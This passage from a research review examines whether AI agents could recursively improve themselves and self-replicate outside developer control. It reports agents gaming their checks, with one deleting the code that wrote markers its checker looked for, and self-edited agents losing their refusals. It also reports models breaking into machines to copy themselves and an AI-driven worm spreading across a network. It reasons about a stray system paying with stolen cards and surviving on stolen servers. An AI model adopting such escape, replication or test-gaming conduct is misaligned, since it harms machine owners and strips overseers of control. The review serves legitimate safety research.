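Burtsev's model also covers research groups that learn from each other. Suppose that a gain at either of two laboratories leads on average to 0.6 of a further gain there and 0.5 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain growth alone, because 0.6 is below one, but together each gain leads to 1.1 more. This supports Hanson's view that the whole field takes off rather than any single project. A stray system that takes ideas without sharing its own adds nothing to the field's growth, but it can still improve as the field advances. Defenders would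 have access to the same advances.

Scaffold edits partly avoid these limits. They need little compute, so a factor of 32 probably overstates the handicap for a system that only rewrites its own tools and instructions. They also avoid the delay that Burtsev adds to the model, which is the time between an improvement and a working successor that uses it. If each gain leads to 1.2 further gains and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much compute is available. The gains from scaffold edits probably run out early, though, and Burtsev shows that self-amplification ends as a line of research approaches its limit.

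### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody can measure λ and β separately, because A has no natural unit. Researchers therefore estimate their ratio, r = λ/β, the number of times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the simple model, growth accelerates if r is above one. In the illustration, r is 2.5 when β is 0.2 and about 0.6 when β is 0.8.

The usual way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over some past period. For instance, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) takes AI efficiency to have grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, and divides the logarithms to get an r of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The comparison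 also covers two Forethought reports, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden).

| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run AI at a fixed score | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
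| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times by domain | none | 1–4 |

Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges also include values below one. Eth and Davidson conclude that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. The estimates don't support a much stronger conclusion, because they come from periods when people did nearly all the research, and chess programs and image classifiers may be poor guides to language models.

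Tadepalli also objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks. Growth keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above one.

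He estimates the capability returns at 3.45 from the growth of time horizons, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because its returns are the lower of the two in 80% of his simulations. Both returns exceed one in 49% of the simulations, but he warns that the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

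### Whether present feedback loops sustain themselves

A high r is not enough if AI does only part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces the whole loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI to more research and back to better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers, and progress accelerates without more people or compute only if that product is above one.

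The first number, r, is estimated at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency. It is estimated at 6.5, with capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research organisation Epoch AI. The third is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index. This rise must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the product of the three numbers to exceed one.

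To see how close AI companies are, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models that are 16 points apart. The older one, released in February 2025, had no clear benefit for engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the strength of the loop roughly 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. If the gain were twofold, the rate would be about 4% per point.

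They conclude that present loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration but seem to be strengthening. An average over 16 points can hide a late rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, for example, the recent rate would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. So the calculation is decent evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

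Their work also describes a lawful equivalent of a stray system seizing machines. More capable AI earns money, which pays for more compute and data to make the next AI more capable. An AI company can already do this, but a stray system would need to earn or steal the money without losing its accounts.

### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If thinking can't replace experiments, a huge supply of AI researchers will end up waiting for compute. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above one, a laboratory can make up for scarce compute with more thinking, for example by choosing its experiments better. If it is below one, the scarce input eventually limits progress.

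Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this number from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. A simple comparison gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking and compute can easily replace each other. But the companies' largest models also grew, so each experiment near that size needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu count such experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, more thinking does not speed up research unless the number of experiments also increases.

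The two answers imply different conditions for explosive growth. If the elasticity is above one, growth explodes when λ exceeds β. If it is below one, growth explodes only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. They had only 27 data points and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

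Software progress may also speed up greatly before a bottleneck takes effect. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses an economists' formula in which a number ρ is negative when progress requires both labour and compute. With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, but at that rate ten years of progress would take four months. A more negative ρ lowers the limit sharply. If ρ were −1 and the two inputs had equal weight, progress could at most double in speed. Epoch AI has similarly argued that if progress requires both inputs, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short, and that how long this takes depends on how strongly progress relies on both.

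The bottleneck is worse for a stray system because the ceiling on research effort is proportional to the compute available for experiments. Small systems may also gain little from many of the best ideas. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A stray system that trained small models might therefore get little from methods that work very well in a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation: researchers found methods suited to large scales because they were working at large scales. A system with little compute would look for different ones.

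### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case against explosive growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies* that Riley Harris has summarised. Thorstad objects that good ideas become harder to find, so the same effort produces less and less progress. Historical evidence supports his premise that ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research.

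Yudkowsky puts the objection mathematically when he discusses the case where k is below one. Suppose an amount of work w improves a system by only log(w), and the system reinvests the gain. If w is 1,000, the first round gives a gain of 6.908, using natural logarithms. Adding that gain to the original work and repeating the calculation gives 6.915, and further rounds hardly change the result. If returns are logarithmic in this way, self-improvement stops almost at once.

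However, growth can still accelerate when ideas get harder to find. In the standard model, this happens when β is positive but smaller than λ. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner, if more contributors work in parallel and shared methods save them from repeating each other's work. Writing, printing and digital networks all helped people in this way. Thorstad's evidence therefore makes explosive growth less plausible but doesn't rule it out. Anyone who expects it still has to show that research effort grows fast enough.

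Yudkowsky replies that human history is a poor guide, because people could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains. He adds that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is extremely oversimplified, and it is also weak evidence about software, since the problems that are hard for natural selection may be quite different from those that are hard for engineers.

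In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, Turchin (2018) raises a more practical objection. He argues that intelligence, unlike the neutrons in a reactor, is only a measure of performance over many tasks, so a system has to test itself to confirm that it has improved. Showing that a chess program is 1% better than its predecessor takes more than 10,000 games. In 10,000 games between equal programs, luck alone typically shifts the result by about 50 wins, so even a score of 5,050 to 4,950 would prove little. Confirming an improvement half as large takes four times as many games, so the amount of testing needed rises steeply as the gains shrink. A more complex system also has more hidden faults to look for.

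This is probably a bigger problem for an agent loose on the internet than for a laboratory. The agent has less compute for tests, and a bad edit might expose or disable it. It could skip the tests, but then faults would build up. Many copies could share the testing, though, and large gains take much less testing to confirm than small ones. Turchin thinks self-improvement could be harmful despite these obstacles. He argues that the combined gains from different levels, together with ordinary learning, could produce a mild form of superintelligence without any recursion.

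### What growth models cannot show

All these models need values for λ and β, or something like them, and a value that fits the past may not fit the future. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of the work it is good at and then stalls on the rest. For example, if code already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency on those chips. An estimate of r doesn't measure how far away such limits are, so two systems with the same r could end up with total gains as different as tenfold and millionfold. Davidson and Houlden therefore have to make the distance to the limits a separate assumption.

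Rapid progress does not prove self-amplification either. Burtsev points out that a laboratory can advance quickly by spending more on people and machines, even while each gain leads to less than one further gain. A newly self-amplifying system may look ordinary for some time. To distinguish self-amplification from progress driven by spending, researchers need to measure how much one improvement contributes to the next over several development cycles. Without such measurements, experts continue to disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on how fast or important the automation of AI research would be, but concluded that extreme scenarios were plausible enough to justify preparing now.

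Self-improvement may also strengthen skills other than the ones a system would need to cause harm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow skills, such as optimising algorithms, from the broad skills that matter in the wider economy, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first. A system could become extremely good at shortening training runs without getting better at hiding from a security team or persuading someone to rent it a server.

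The data behind these estimates come mainly from software research by paid researchers who had lawful hardware and colleagues to check their work. Nobody has measured λ or β for a system running on machines it might lose at any moment. Its returns could be lower than a laboratory's because it would have to spend part of its effort on keeping itself running. They could also look higher for a while, because it could use published methods that took others years to develop.

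## Experiments and laboratory records on AI improving AI

In the closest thing to a direct test of the growth premise, an agent edits itself while researchers record its scores. Most of these experiments let the agent change only its scaffold. A rising score shows that an agent can improve itself, but not that the improvement is recursive.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a modern AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. Their system starts with one coding agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in Python software, each round goes as follows:

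1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, and the copy becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt 200 in all.
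5. The new agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The selection rule keeps the search from getting stuck on one promising agent. With the experiment's settings, an agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, if neither has offspring. Once the better agent has nine working offspring and the other still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. The line that led to the best agent on SWE-bench included two versions that did worse than their parents.

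After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so part of its apparent gain there was probably luck. The changes were ordinary engineering. The agents gained ways to view a few lines of a file at a time, replace one piece of text without overwriting the rest, and try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt.

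Much of the system stayed fixed. The weights of the underlying models never changed, and the agents could not alter the archive or the rules for picking parents. The researchers chose the benchmarks and supplied the compute. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Testing accounts for much of that bill. Running sixty SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing a thousand edits that way would cost $350,000. The software company's agent, which tries thousands of edits in a weekend, would run out of money on its payment card long before it had tested that many. Sixty Polyglot tasks with a cheaper model cost $5, so testing a thousand edits would cost $5,000. How much an agent can improve itself on one card therefore depends heavily on what it costs to tell a good edit from a bad one.

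To test whether self-improvement mattered, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. The agents it produced improved early on and then levelled off, while those in the self-editing version kept improving. This is some evidence that a better coding agent is also better at editing coding agents. However, the two versions were soon working on different code, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of a better editor from that of a better starting point.

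The evolved scaffold also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. A stray system that replaced its weights with newer ones might therefore keep much of the gains from editing its scaffold.

### Stronger models and cheaper searches

Several groups have since built similar systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives figures for one of them, the Self-Improving Coding Agent from 2025. The table lists these figures alongside results from newer systems.

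| System | Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | SWE-bench Verified, random subset | 17% | 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% |

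The models and tasks differ, so the table is not a ranking of the systems. The Mendel system's starting score on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of SWE-bench, was higher than the Darwin system's final score. Newer weights probably explain most of that difference. A stray system could improve more by downloading a better model than by editing its own scaffold for weeks.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed what an agent looks at before it edits itself. Agents in earlier systems worked from the record of a single failure, which might be peculiar to that task. In the Mendel system, an agent can also compare its attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. With the same number of edits and tests, the Mendel system scored 93.2% on Polyglot, against 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel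 Machine, an earlier system that chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two systems scored 78.3% and 73.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. Luck alone typically shifts scores in that range by five or six points, so this comparison shows very little. The Polyglot result is more convincing. Its scaffold also raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7% without further editing.

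A stray system with a stolen payment card could afford to rent the hardware that Liu and colleagues used. They ran an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The Polyglot search took about 40 hours and made only 24 edits. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the whole search would cost about $1,000.

An even cheaper approach is to leave out the benchmark tests. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, dated November 2026) describes ELITE, an agent that proposes several changes and makes each one in a separate copy of itself. Fixed scripts check that the copies run. The agent then reads their code, decides which ideas fit together, and writes them into a single new version. It never sees how any version scores on a benchmark.

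ELITE nevertheless rose from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin and Huxley systems reached 86.7% and 88.3% on the same tasks, but took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. ELITE's result weakens Turchin's objection that a self-improving system must do more and more testing as its gains shrink, at least for the early gains. It doesn't remove the objection, because Ren and colleagues still needed a benchmark to tell that the agent had improved. Performance also collapsed when they removed the scripts that rejected broken copies.

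A released agent does not need to set aside time to improve itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task. All these results support a modest version of the growth premise, in which an agent makes useful changes to its scaffold at low cost. They are much weaker evidence for an explosion, because a benchmark score can't go above 100% and most of the searches stopped after a few dozen edits.

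### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

Weco AI, a company that makes an AI research agent, has tried to test recursive self-improvement directly. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run of the company's system AIDE², which rewrites a research agent's code and measures how well the new version does on machine-learning and programming tasks. The system kept a rewrite only if it improved results on data hidden from the agent. It kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had spent two years on scored 0.749.

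The gains extended beyond the chosen tasks. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four outside benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which had played no part in the run. Much of the improvement came from managing the search better. The original agent kept refining its best solution and reread its whole history at each step, while the final one switched between strategies and read short summaries. On two of the benchmarks, the summaries made its prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

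The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps between them don't tend to shrink, as they should if each gain made the next easier to find. But the main run is a poor test of this, because Weco's human-designed agent proposed all the rewrites and never changed. The run was self-improvement only in the sense that one research agent was rewriting another of similar design.

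Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and had it propose rewrites in place of the human-designed agent. Both arms started from the same code and made three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-designed agent. This could mean it made improvements faster, but three runs are too few to tell. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a proper test would cost too much.

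*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) covers 114 studies of self-improving AI, 90 of which described their own systems as recursive. Twenty-six of those 90 claimed to have produced a better improver. Only four of the 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of these comparisons, and the fourth gave mixed results.

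In a test of one of them, a system called MetaRSI, the original improver worked on one copy of a released system and an updated improver worked on another. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9, a ratio of about 1.5. If five updates in a row each brought the same ratio, the last improver would add nearly seven times as much as the first. If the ratio soon fell to one, the improver would stop getting better. A single comparison can't distinguish these cases. Another study in the audit came closer by testing improvers from five successive rounds on the same starting agent. It reported that the process helped, but did not state that the improvers had equal budgets.

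Chen and colleagues found other weaknesses in the evidence. Only 60% of the 90 studies tested the final system on tasks that hadn't been used to choose it. Only 22% repeated the whole improvement process at least twice and tested the results, so many of the reported gains could be due to luck. In a random sample that people coded by hand, these two shares were lower, at 45% and 14%. Only 37% of the 90 studies compared the system with an alternative that had the same budget. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a self-improving agent beat its earlier version just because it had more attempts.

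There is good evidence that agents can improve their scaffolds, and a little evidence that the improved agents are better at making further improvements. There is hardly any evidence on whether the effect grows over many rounds, as it would have to for an intelligence explosion.

### Agents that train themselves

Zhang and colleagues left training out of the Darwin experiment because of the compute training needs. Other researchers have had fairly small models produce their own training material. In one method, Absolute-Zero, a single model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, and training on the results changes its weights.

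Coding suits this method because a computer can run the answer to test whether it works. Without such a check, a system can improve by its own measure without getting better at the task. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, although the share that were correct did not change. In a robotics study they also cite, new skills kept passing the system's tests while the robot never completed the task.

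Large companies can use AI to improve the training of large models. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites AlphaEvolve, an agent for improving algorithms that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Those algorithms include the ones that train the models AlphaEvolve runs on. This lets a model help produce its successor, which scaffold editing can't do. But the process depends on the company's data centres, and a stray copy of the agent would lose access to them.

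### Whether safe behaviour survives self-modification

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents become less safe as they improve themselves, comparing them before and after changes to their weights, memory, tools or workflow. Nobody in these experiments was trying to make the agents dangerous.

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on the large open-weight model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and kept notes on strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 54.4% of these requests when it had the notes, down from 99.4% without them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the attempts it no longer refused still failed.

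The weights were the same throughout, so an agent's goals, as expressed in its behavior, can shift when only its notes change. This complicates the argument, made in reply to Salib, that scaffold edits carry little risk because they don't change the weights. But the original agent had no notes, so part of the drop may come from adding any long piece of coding advice to the prompt.

An agent can also learn bad shortcuts from its memory. Shao and colleagues gave models records of past actions and their ratings in 40 made-up cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models of 2025 often copied highly rated actions even when this went against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a service agent offered refunds nobody had asked for, and a medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

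Self-training had similar effects. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested after training on self-generated data had become less safe. In two Absolute-Zero runs of 200 steps, they measured safety every ten steps and found a gradual decline. A computer-using agent that had trained on its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Most of these models were small. Companies might prevent such losses by adding safety examples to the training data, but nobody would do this for a system running outside anyone's control.

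Agents can also cheat on the tests meant to guide them. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin system to stop a model from falsely claiming to have used tools. They detected false claims by looking for markers in the agent's logs. One agent got a perfect score after two edits by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The checking code was hidden from the agents in this experiment, and they cheated more often when it was visible.

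In AIDE², by contrast, gaming became less common. On a task that rewards fast code for graphics chips, the first agent gamed the speed measurement in 55% of 38 test cases and the final agent in 32%, although nobody had selected for this change. The final agent also repaired a faulty scoring script that it could have left alone. Self-modification therefore doesn't always make behavior worse, and the outcome may depend on whether the selection tests reward real results. AIDE² judged agents on hidden data, which made gaming the visible score less useful.

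These findings are more relevant to the premise about harm than to the one about growth. If an agent edits itself over a weekend, Friday's safety test may no longer describe it. The findings don't show that an agent would acquire a goal that gave it a reason to escape. Most of the failures involved obeying a harmful request or pursuing a high rating, and a person usually has to supply the request or the rating.

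### Laboratories' own records

AI companies can study self-improvement on a much larger scale, but they report most of the results themselves and have commercial reasons to look advanced. Anthropic tests how much Claude can speed up model-training code. The company reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

The figure depends on the starting code as well as on Claude. Code that can be made 52 times faster was running at no more than about 2% of its possible speed. Engineers have already spent years tuning the code that trains large models, so it has much less room for improvement. The result is good evidence that Claude has become better at this kind of engineering, but it doesn't mean Anthropic now trains models 52 times faster.

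Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In September 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

The index is compatible with the lack of a doubling. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the share of research that Claude leads isn't a share of working hours, and Claude also helps with research that people lead. By the same arithmetic, later increases would matter more, and going from 50% to 75% would double the maximum speed-up.

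Anthropic's September finding also supports Cunningham and colleagues' doubts about the engineers' claim that Claude made them four times as productive. A bottleneck such as compute could also explain the gap. As evidence for the growth premise, these records show that AI is doing a rising share of the work, but they do not yet show that this work speeds up progress enough to make it self-sustaining.

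An outside check suggests that the open-ended parts of research are harder to automate than the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. The study covered only two questions, and researchers may judge work harshly when it departs from their own approach. Still, the result fits the experiments on scaffolds, where agents do well when a score shows whether they have succeeded.

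The engineering part of this result would have surprised some experts a year earlier. Around the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that AI models were very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own. That judgement is now out of date, but he and Tom Davidson of Forethought also raised the compute bottleneck as an objection, and the newer records don't refute it.

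A stray system could improve a little without doing original research, by repeatedly editing its scaffold to raise a score. Agents already do this kind of work well. More extreme growth would probably require the system to choose good research questions and recognise worthwhile answers, and Kirgis and colleagues found agents weak at both.

### What the developers supplied

In nearly all of this work, the developers paid for the compute and kept it running. They also supplied clean tasks with reliable scores. When an edit broke an agent, the software around it restored an earlier version. A released system could keep backups too, but it would have to store them somewhere safe and restore them itself.

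Interruptions would also make long searches harder. Suppose a system ran the Mendel search on stolen machines and had a 2% chance each hour of losing them. The 40-hour Polyglot search would have about a 45% chance of finishing without interruption, and the 96-hour search on SWE-bench Verified would have about a 14% chance. Saving its progress would help, since a scaffold's code takes up little space, but the system would still need to find other machines powerful enough to run its model.

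The Darwin and Mendel experiments could not show whether an agent would manage this, because the researchers isolated the agents from the internet. The agents never had to find a machine, pay for it or keep its owner from switching it off.

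## Tests of whether an AI agent can copy itself and keep running

To survive outside its maker's control, an agent needs money or compute, the model's weights, a working installation on a new machine, and a way to keep running when people try to remove it. Most tests cover only one or two of these. They also mostly measure whether an agent can copy itself, rather than whether it would try without being asked.

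How hard it is to get the weights depends on the model. If the software company's agent runs an open-weight model on the company's own server, it already has the weights. If it uses a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines and the agent only exchanges messages with those machines. Any copies of the agent then depend on an account that the developer can close.

### From simple tasks to RepliBench

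METR (formerly ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI systems, ran an early evaluation in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" as an agent's ability to make money, turn it into computing power, install and improve itself on new systems, and change strategy when one fails. The definition left out stealing the model's weights so that the test would still be useful if somebody leaked them.

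Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to tricking a volunteer into revealing a login. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one run of more than a hundred actions, an agent wrote a personalised email for the volunteer after researching a different person with the same name. The tasks were easier than real replication, and the researchers supplied accounts for most tasks because agents often failed to open their own. They concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate in the wild, but that the tests could not rule it out for the next generation of models.

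The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI, uses a larger benchmark from 2025 called RepliBench. It has separate tasks for obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing a model on new compute and keeping it there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. This measure is generous because, if the attempts are independent, an agent with a 7% chance of success on each attempt will pass about half of the tasks.

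AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that models' scores on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining money and compute but struggled to copy themselves onto that compute and keep access to it. AISI warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI's judgement that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

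Scores on separate tasks also overstate how often an agent would get through the whole process. An agent with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time.

### Agents that break into a machine and copy themselves

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade Research tested the stages together. In each run, an agent on one machine had to break into a second machine on an isolated network, copy a model and scaffold onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. The researchers put a single easy security flaw in the second machine and gave the agent that machine's address. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table gives the results for the first target. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

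| Model | Weights | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | open | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | closed | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | closed | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
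| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | closed | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | closed | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Comparisons between open and closed models are therefore rough. Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate, but it had a smaller model to copy and used a different scaffold. GPT-5.4 also produced a working copy in only 15% of its runs, including those where it refused.

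Installing a working copy was usually harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced only six working copies. Its successor, released three months later, produced 29 in 36 runs. AISI's 2025 finding that models were weak at installing a copy may therefore already be out of date, at least for simple environments.

The copies could sometimes make further copies. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9% of 114 runs against a second target and 6% of 94 runs against later ones, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one prompt to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention. One successful chain shows that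 this is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it would work.

A success rate of 6% may be enough for the number of copies to grow. That happens if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it, which takes 17 attempts at 6% and just over three at 33%. Air and colleagues found that each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so time is unlikely to be the main limit. They think the bottleneck would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, but they did not test whether an agent could find them.

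In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment that did include a choice of targets. They released an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, all with planted weaknesses. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip. In 15 runs of seven days each, it copied itself to an average of 61.8% of the machines. Only 44% of its attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, but the copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed.

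Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. Copies on the other machines relied on a model running elsewhere for their reasoning. A stray system could therefore spread to many machines that are too weak to run its model, but all these copies would stop working if defenders found and shut down the few machines running it.

Guan and colleagues made replication easier in two ways. They gave the worm purpose-built tools for copying itself, because it had kept making errors without them. With the tools, it copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. They also ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs during the main experiment, so new copies did not have to install it. When they tested installation separately on machines with their own GPUs, 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%) succeeded.

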